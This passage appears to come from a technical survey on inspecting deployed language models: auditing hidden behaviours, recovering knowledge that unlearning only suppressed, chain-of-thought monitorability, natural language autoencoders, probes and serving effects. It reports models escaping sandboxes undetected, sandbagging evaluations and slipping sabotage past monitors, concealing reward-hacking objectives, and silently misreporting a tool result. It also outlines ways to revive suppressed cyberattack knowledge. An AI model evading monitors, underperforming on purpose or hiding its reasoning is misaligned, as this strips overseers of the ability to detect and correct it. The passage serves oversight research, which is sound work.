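Shone and Dunlap tested directly how much the internals add. The figures come from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*. The study used 68 small sets of add-on weights, 58 of which gave a model some hidden behaviour, such as a false belief, a trick for gaming rewards or an assumption about the user's gender. The other ten were clean controls. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each model without knowing its training, and made three attempts at each of the 58:

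| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| All of this, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One model talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. The audit's prompts never mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the replies. The auditor still identified the behaviour in all three attempts by using neuron readings.

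This is the best reply to the claim that examining outputs is enough, because the same auditor did the same job with different tools. It doesn't show how large the advantage would be elsewhere, since these were mostly narrow fine-tunes of the kind that leave strong traces, and another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers against a description of the training. The percentages also cover only the models that had something to detect. An auditor who suspects every model would do well on that measure, so the ten clean models are just as important for judging the method.

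### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge that a model picked up in pretraining, such as how to attack computer systems. Developers usually check it by testing the model on the subject. A score no better than guessing may not mean the knowledge is gone, because in the harm-pressure study the answer was still present when the score was near chance.

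Experiments that test models from outside support this doubt. In Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), information that seemed forgotten on standard tests came back when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then asked about others that nobody could infer from these. According to 新智元, accuracy on the other facts returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning had not supplied those facts, so the models must have kept them in some form.

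Shone and Dunlap studied how knowledge stays hidden in 23 publicly available unlearned models. They used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. On the usual test, where the model picks a letter from A to D, some models scored close to 25 per cent. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of these questions, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

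The study found two main ways that models hide an answer. In models trained with four common unlearning algorithms, the answer seems to form partway through the network, and the last layers then suppress it. These algorithms mostly amplified neurons that are active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50 and in one case several hundred. This change is crude and has little to do with cybersecurity knowledge itself.

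The other way works like a backdoor. Text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption in the model's computation, so the model can't use what it knows to answer. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked like this. With two of them, K-FADE and CUT, the model ranked the correct answer first on 32 to 47 per cent of questions. Unlearning had shifted the activations on such text in one common direction, and removing that direction raised the figure to between 72 and 84 per cent.

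The starting figures for K-FADE and CUT are below half, so these models could easily have been mistaken for ones whose knowledge had really been deleted. A low score on the probability test is therefore weak evidence of deletion too, and the knowledge in the nine models outside the group of 14 may just be better hidden. In several models, resetting a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour returned some of the suppressed answers to first place.

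Removing a fact entirely takes more extensive changes. In Shone and Dunlap's companion study, 15 of 18 test facts disappeared only after changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. When they changed the neurons behind the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model's answer switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer who fitted the remaining clues. Many of these neurons also serve other knowledge, as the "John" neuron does, so completely deleting one subject could damage knowledge of others.

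Unlearning that hides an answer still has some value when people can use the model only through its developer's interface, because they can't reset its neurons or fine-tune it freely. If the weights are open, anyone able to run these experiments can also undo the unlearning.

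## Reasoning that models do without writing it down

A model that has undergone unlearning can still hold an answer that never appears in its reply, and the steps leading to an answer can be hidden in the same way. A language model can work through a problem in its chain of thought, which is the text it writes before answering, or within a forward pass, which is a single run of the network from the input tokens to the probabilities for the next token. Each token in the chain of thought becomes part of the input for the next, so a result such as "17 × 24 = 408" stays available to later steps. Intermediate results within a forward pass exist only as activations, as "spider" did when Claude worked out how many legs the animal that spins webs has.

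The architecture limits how many sequential steps a model can compute in one pass. Layer 40 can use the output of layer 39 at the same and earlier positions, but the output of layer 50 can reach layer 10 only through the token the model picks. In a 60-layer model, a chain of computation therefore cannot exceed 60 layers without passing through a written token. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain could be 60,000 layers long, but it would pass through text about a thousand times. A token from a vocabulary of 262,000 carries at most 18 bits, far less than a vector of several thousand numbers can hold.

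Long reasoning therefore has to leave a trail of text, and people can read that text without a probe or a dictionary of features. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the opportunity may be fragile. If a model can solve a problem within one pass, it can leave the solution out of its text or write down something else. (Outsiders often see only a summary of the text, so most evidence comes from developers and government testers.)

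### Measuring what the text reveals

The UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed three kinds of test to measure the monitorability of chains of thought, usually with a second language model as the monitor. In an intervention test, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to tell how the model reached its answer. In an outcome-property test, it has to tell whether the answer has a certain property, such as containing code that cheats.

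The team released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), with code for its score:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate}\times\text{true negative rate}.$$

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of bad cases and clears 90 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.72. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero.

### How training moves the work

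In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it follows instructions about what its reasoning may contain, which they call controllability. They found that lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase controllability. They call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as developers scale them up.

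Pretraining plausibly improves unwritten reasoning because ordinary text often states a result without the working. To predict the number after "which comes to", a model must calculate it within one pass, and pretraining rewards it for doing so. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. The correlation can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of things that tend to accompany it, such as more layers and more training. This hardly matters for forecasting, since developers usually improve all of them together.

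The evidence on post-training is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had little control over their chains of thought. Control increased somewhat with model size, but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes better-aligned reasoning as a by-product of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These results don't necessarily contradict the November study, because post-training covers many procedures and their effects probably depend on what they reward.

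Models can also learn to control their reasoning. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned models to follow instructions about their reasoning and tested them on a different benchmark. Their control rose by an average of 5.9 per cent, or 5.0 per cent without the one instruction type that closely resembled the training data.

Developers could also train for the opposite. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The usual measure of this is mutual information. For a prompt $x$, a chain of thought $c$ and an output $y$, it is

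$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(y\mid c,x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If reading the chain of thought raises the probability of the eventual output from 0.25 to 0.75, the text supplies about 1.6 bits of information about that output. The team tested the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor or fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and monitorability improved in all three. The method needs no monitor, so it doesn't train the model to fool one. But a chain of thought that only states the answer is also very informative about it, so developers would still have to check whether the text gives the reasons.

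### Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra

AISI tests leading models before release. The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI summarised the trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which is based on that report. The figures below come from a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

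In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best result was on problems that would take such a student about six minutes. In another test, AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use, without being told to.

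A third experiment tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions, not its reasoning. Models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. For a newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, the figure was 32 per cent.

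The Mythos figure comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes refusals, which made up 64 per cent of the model's runs. If Mythos refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16 per cent of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The experiment gives some idea of how well oversight would work if the text stopped being informative, though it doesn't measure hidden reasoning.

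OpenAI's own tests also found a decline. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The technology site The Stack, quoting the system card, reports that Astra's chains of thought are shorter than before and more often empty or nearly empty.

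OpenAI found no sign of steganography, meaning reasoning hidden inside text that looks unrelated. It infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the depth argument, but the limit rises as models do more reasoning in each pass, and a 40-minute maths problem is already fairly demanding.

Some of the reassuring figures are also hard to interpret. Across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that wrote down less of its reasoning would get fewer of them for the same behaviour. OpenAI's measure of how often Astra reasons about its graders and monitors similarly counts only reasoning that appears in the text.

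### Models that reason in vectors

The 60-layer limit applies to the standard design. A looped transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth, runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If a 60-layer model ran 20 of its layers four times, its longest unwritten chain would grow to 120 layers with no extra weights. Another design feeds the final vector back as the next input instead of a token, which removes the text from the chain. Meta researchers built an experimental model of this kind, Coconut, in 2024. There is no public evidence that any widely used model works this way, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of Astra.

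An article reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) says that Astra still writes a chain of thought and that its use of loops appears limited. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, fears that OpenAI could scale up the technique until models reason almost entirely in vectors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring is a core goal of the company's research. The Stack reports that OpenAI is confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's drop in monitorability. Even if OpenAI is right about Astra, that doesn't address Greenblatt's concern about what more loops would do.

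A developer can still record a looped model's activations. Decoding them would take extra work, because the same layer may hold different information on its first and fourth runs, and a lens fitted to one run might fail on another.

### Natural language autoencoders

If a model writes down less of its reasoning, inspectors have to look for the rest in its activations. A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, and the J-lens gives a list of single tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in several short passages. Anthropic also used the NLA on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

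An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser is a full copy. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the software inserts the activation $h$, suitably scaled, where one token's embedding would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a description $z$. The reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer that $h$ came from, with a learned linear map and constant on top. It reads only $z$ and tries to reproduce $h$. Training minimises the average error

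$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right],$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The score is the share of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$ and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

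Plain copies can't do this at first, because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer vector in place of an embedding. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a model would be thinking about at the end of each text snippet. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage, the verbaliser's reward rises with how accurately the reconstructor recovers $h$ from its text, while the reconstructor trains on the same texts by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its starting style. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

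The training objective doesn't measure whether a description is readable or true. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while the FVE kept rising. A description with an FVE of 0.7 can also leave out something important, because a part of the vector with little variance can have most of the influence on the output, as in the J-lens experiments.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

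Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote any of it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. One user wrote about vodka and got a reply in Russian, but the descriptions mentioned Russian before vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed the drink to champagne. The team suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language. This is the most convincing check in the study because the faulty examples exist independently of the NLA.

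In another case, Opus 4.6 was required to use a code tool to calculate a sum whose answer is 491. Testers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. A separate method, which traces how sparse-autoencoder features influence an output, supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

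The reconstructor also allows causal tests. A researcher can edit a description, convert the original and edited versions into vectors, and add the difference to the model's activation. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", replacing the description's references to rabbits with references to mice made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

A second edit tested a less direct effect. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common than a random vector did. The edit added nothing about odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by promoting a word. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce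 it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers usually detect this only when the model mentions its suspicion. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, it declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's output included "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

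To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader read the 50 descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to an evaluation. More than 5 per cent of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any.

Counting a transcript as showing awareness because of one description in 50 could easily produce false alarms. If each description had a 3 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, 78 per cent of transcripts without awareness would be counted. The rate in the controls was far lower. Only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own programming work were counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a rate below 1 per cent for real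 Claude.ai conversations.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the team changed conditions that should affect that belief. Adding a vector for being tested to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise. The vector experiment shows that the NLA can detect the added vector, but not that the model suspected a test without it. The prompt rewrites come closer to testing whether it did.

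The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't estimate how strongly the model suspects a test. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, because 50 tokens from a very long response often missed the passage where the model expressed it. The measurements don't show whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

### Finding a hidden objective

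The team then tested whether NLAs help an auditor. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why the model behaved this way.

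Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to any training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text found features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. The NLA's advantage had limits:

- It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.
- When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fictional study, searching worked well by itself and the NLA gave no benefit. It did help agents that could search all the training data, because they mostly looked in the post-training part.
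- An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

### Whether a fluent description adds content

A verbaliser is a whole language model, so it could draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain, whereas a probe is too simple to invent much. The reconstruction error only partly protects against this. For example, if an activation represents little more than "Korean dynastic history", the reconstructor might recover it just as well from a description that names a particular chronicle as from the accurate phrase, even if the input text never mentions that chronicle.

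NLAs do make errors of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the text the model had read and found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed about the same throughout training. Most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims were more likely to be true if they concerned the general theme rather than names or quotations, or if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

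They also tested for hidden codes between the two parts. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on their ordinary meaning. This rules out most hidden codes, but the claims in the descriptions could still be false.

All these error rates are for claims about the text the model read, which anyone can check against that text. The claims that matter most to an auditor, such as "the model suspects it is being tested", can't be checked this way, and their error rate is unknown. Testing them requires outside evidence, such as the faulty training examples or the edits.

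The hidden-objective audit raises a further doubt, because both parts of its NLA started as copies of the altered Haiku. The verbaliser's weights therefore contained knowledge of the fictional study, and it could have named reward-model bias partly from memory. That would still be useful to the auditor, since the copied weights came from the model under investigation, but it would be weaker evidence that the activation contained the idea. A good control would be to apply an NLA built from an ordinary Haiku to the altered model's activations. This looks feasible, because the researchers report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model.

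### Cost and live monitoring

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end Nvidia chips. NLAs therefore suit investigations of selected passages, while a system that checks every conversation needs a method that uses less compute, such as probes.

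In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team prioritized monitors that read activations directly. OpenAI also concluded from Astra's results that auditing has to go beyond the chain of thought. Simple monitors may also catch some things that NLAs miss. For instance, a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger even when other tools can detect it in the model's activations.

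## How serving a model changes its internal states

A provider has the model's weights, but the weights alone don't determine the activations. The vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ depends on the weights $\theta$ and on every token up to that point:

$$h_{l,i} = f_l(\theta;\, t_1, \dots, t_i).$$

In a deployed assistant, the user typed only some of the tokens the model processes. The rest include the system prompt, chat-format markers, retrieved documents and tool results. An engineer who gives the model only the user's question and records its activations is studying a different computation from the one that produced the reply.

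A transcript that shows every message and every chain of thought may differ from the input the model received. When a user selects the "Think Max" mode of DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek adds an instruction demanding exhaustive reasoning to the start of the system prompt. The software also drops the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives in an ordinary conversation, but keeps all of it in conversations with tools.

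### Chat formats

Assistant models are usually designed for input in a chat template, a pattern of special tokens that marks where each message begins and ends. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight small open models' replies with and without the template, using prompts that invited them to describe themselves. With the template, 53 per cent of replies contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1 per cent contained a claim to have feelings or experiences. Without it, but with the same weights, disclaimers fell to 36 per cent and claims of feelings or experiences rose to 15 per cent.

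Removing the template also changed the activations. Maczan averaged them in a middle layer and drew a line from the base model's average to that of the assistant with its template. Without the template, the assistant's average lay only 38 per cent of the way along this line. That figure probably overstates the template's direct effect, because the wording of the replies also changed. A steering test gives better evidence. With the template still removed, adding a single direction to the activations brought disclaimers back to at least their usual rate in three of the models. The control was less clean, since a random direction of the same size lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points in one of the three.

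The chat template also affects where to read a model's internal states. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that models place different numbers of template tokens around a message, which can change the best position for extracting a steering vector. For example, the last input token might be a question mark in one set-up and a marker that opens the assistant's turn in another.

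Even the layout of a user's message can mislead a probe. Researchers looking for evaluation awareness often train a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chatbot requests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had another model rewrite ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe had mostly learned to recognise layout.

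Training on examples that mixed layout and purpose cut the error to 7.2 per cent. The new probe also recognised every conversational test prompt, but these all came from one dataset, so it may only have learned what that dataset looks like.

### Probes on long inputs

The best evidence from a commercial model comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The paper describes probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

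They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which they had placed an attack request before, after or inside a large body of code. A probe has to combine its readings at all these tokens into one score. The simplest takes the average of $w\cdot h_j$ over the tokens. An attention probe takes a weighted average:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}},$$

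where $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small network has processed it, and $q$ and $v$ are learned vectors.

Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that each score +5, while every other token scores −1. The simple average is 4 with ten other tokens, but with 900,000 it falls to almost −1, nearly the same as for a prompt with no attack. Even if the attention probe gives each attack token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, its score on the long prompt is still −0.68.

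Taking the highest score instead of an average avoids this dilution but creates many more chances for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold, about 59 per cent of harmless 900,000-token prompts will trigger an alarm. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
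|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, scored by its highest token | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The window version was trained only on short prompts, yet it caught nearly all the long attacks with few false alarms. The activations must therefore still have contained a usable signal that the averaging had obscured. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory.

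The preferred probe still missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompts as text, missed 21 per cent. A combined system that used the probe for clear cases and sent the rest, about 8 per cent, to Flash had a lower overall error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Low-precision weights

Providers often store weights with fewer bits than the 16 that researchers usually work with, which saves memory and time. In the simplest method, a weight $w$ becomes

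$$\hat w = s\cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s),$$

where $s$ is the step size. With four bits there are only 16 possible values for each setting of $s$. If the step is 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.04 becomes zero. Every layer then computes something slightly different, and later layers receive the changed result.

DeepSeek-V4 uses a 4-bit format for its expert weights, which take up much of its memory. DeepSeek simulates the rounding during post-training so the model can adapt to it. The training system keeps a 32-bit master copy of these weights, but the deployed model runs on the 4-bit versions, so activations computed from the master copy wouldn't exactly match the ones that produced a user's reply. DeepSeek also lowered the precision of the scores that select stored entries for attention. The lower-precision scores recovered 99.7 per cent of the original selections, so one or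 two entries out of 512 would typically differ.

Rounding a model's numbers to lower precision detectably changes its internal states. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) gave the same prompts to 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of four open models. Immediately after the first rounded layer, a linear probe on the residual stream at the last prompt token could identify the version with almost perfect accuracy. Using only the text the versions wrote, the probe was right less than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

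Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder made for the original model still works on a rounded one. A feature "survived" if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9 on the same text. In Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
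| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, the model's predictions improved on this measure while nearly a fifth of its features degraded, so checking only the output would have missed the change. Features with weak peak activations degraded most. The 4-bit result is a poor guide to commercial models because Duan used the crudest form of rounding, which badly damaged the model itself.

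Quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to lower precision, affects some inspection tools less than others. In *One Vector or Many?* (2026), steering fitted at full precision still worked on 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Gemma and Granite models. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports no major change in the number of dead neurons, though other effects varied by model and dataset. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) cites 840 comparisons in which rounding barely affected how well probes ranked examples. It also cites work in which 4-bit rounding cut refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points with little loss of output quality, and probes detected the damage poorly.

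These results are compatible because rounding, like post-training, can shift the activations in a way that one probe detects easily but that barely changes another probe's score. If a feature's signal is weak, a smaller shift can cause errors in detecting it. None of these studies tested DeepSeek-V4, whose training prepared it for rounding, so its provider would need to check each tool on the version it serves.

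### Cached prefixes

Attention needs only the keys and values from earlier tokens, so providers cache them. If a new request begins with the same system prompt or document as an earlier one, the software can load the cached entries instead of running the network on that text again. The new run then doesn't compute residual-stream vectors for the cached text, so a hook can't record them.

A live probe that reads only newly computed activations could miss an attack hidden in a document that is already cached. To prevent this, the provider could store the probe's results with the cached entries. This takes little space for an attention probe. Kramár and colleagues show how to update its score one token at a time, which requires storing only a running numerator and denominator for each of the probe's attention heads.

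DeepSeek-V4 stores its caches on disk, but each compressed entry merges several tokens, so nobody can recover the individual vectors from it. The model also keeps uncompressed entries for the most recent 128 tokens. Storing uncompressed entries for the whole text would take about eight times as much space as storing the compressed ones. One option is to store no uncompressed entries and recompute the last $128\times L$ tokens of the prefix, where $L$ is the number of layers. This is 5,504 tokens for the 43-layer V4-Flash.

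A hook would record vectors for all 5,504 tokens, but many would be wrong. The earliest are computed without the recent entries they originally drew on, and the error spreads by another 128 tokens with each layer. Only the last 128 tokens are sure to have correct entries in every layer. A provider that wants the missing vectors can rerun the whole prefix from its tokens, since earlier tokens can't depend on later ones.

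### Draft tokens and changes of model

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. In the standard version, if the draft model gives a token probability $q$ and the large model gives it $p$, the software accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. For example, when $q=0.8$ and $p=0.6$, it accepts the token 75 per cent of the time. After a rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement for the rejected token so that the large model's output probabilities stay unchanged.

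In speculative decoding, the draft model is a separate network, so its activations don't explain why the large model accepted a token. The large model also computes activations for tokens it then rejects, so a monitor that logs all of them could raise an alarm about a sentence that never appeared in the reply.

Liu and Li (2026), in *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference*, check several alternative continuations at once. This is difficult in V4-Flash because a compressed entry could mix tokens from two continuations that can't both be accepted. They therefore compress each continuation separately in temporary memory and keep only the states of the accepted one. With a budget of eight tokens to check per round, the model accepted about three on average, so most of the candidates' states were discarded.

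Providers can also switch models within a conversation, as Anthropic does when Fable's safeguards pass a flagged query to an Opus model. The second model can read the conversation so far but has to compute its own keys and values. A probe fitted to Fable would give meaningless scores on Opus, so providers have to log which model produced each reply.

DeepSeek's V4 handles some small tasks itself. Chatbots often use a separate model to decide whether a question needs a web search, but V4 makes this decision when the software appends a special token to the input, which lets V4 reuse the cache. An investigator can therefore look for the reasons behind a search in V4's activations.

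### The cost of keeping everything

Consider a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes per number. Saving the stream once per layer takes

$$80\times 8{,}192\times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

per token, or about 1.3 MB. A million tokens take about 1.3 TB, and a service that processes a billion tokens a day would fill 1.3 million GB daily. That leaves out attention weights and neurons. V4-Flash has a narrower stream and fewer layers, but its four parallel streams bring it to about 1.4 MB per token.

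A token's number in the vocabulary fits in four bytes, so a million tokens take only 4 MB. Storing the tokens and recomputing the activations when something goes wrong therefore takes far less space than storing the activations. Live monitoring can use small probes, which read each activation while it is in memory and keep only a score.

Saving activations makes more sense during research. For a probe trained on a single layer, Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations on disk, which takes about 16 KB per token in the example above. Researchers whose probes read many layers have preferred to recompute the activations.

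### Replaying an incident

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files, and the provider wants to know what was in its activations just before. Asking the model the same question again may not help, because if the behaviour occurs in one reply in a thousand, the new reply will probably look normal. To recompute the activations behind the original reply, the provider needs to feed the recorded tokens, including the hidden ones, back through the network.

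DeepSeek's training system keeps a suitable record. It logs each token as soon as the model generates it and rebuilds the cache from the log after a hardware failure. For agents, it also records every command and result in order. During a replay, it returns the saved results instead of running the commands again. In the example, a second run could delete more files or find that a web page had changed.

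The same tokens and weights can produce slightly different activations because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,010. The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on how many other users' requests it is processing at the same time. When two experts or two stored entries have nearly equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one the model selects, and the activations can then diverge noticeably.

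DeepSeek wrote its low-level code so that the result for a token is identical to the last bit wherever the token sits in a batch, and the company reports little loss of speed. It did this by avoiding some common ways of splitting one calculation across parts of a chip, or by fixing the order in which the partial results are added. Its stated aims are debugging and consistency between training and use, but an incident investigation also needs bit-identical results.

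Exact replay is most useful for causal tests. An investigator might remove a feature that represents "the user wants these files gone" and check whether the probability of the delete command falls. If two unedited replays give different probabilities, the investigator has to run the edited and unedited versions many times to separate the edit's effect from noise. With deterministic code, one run of each is enough to measure the edit's effect in that incident.

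## What outsiders can see of a deployed model

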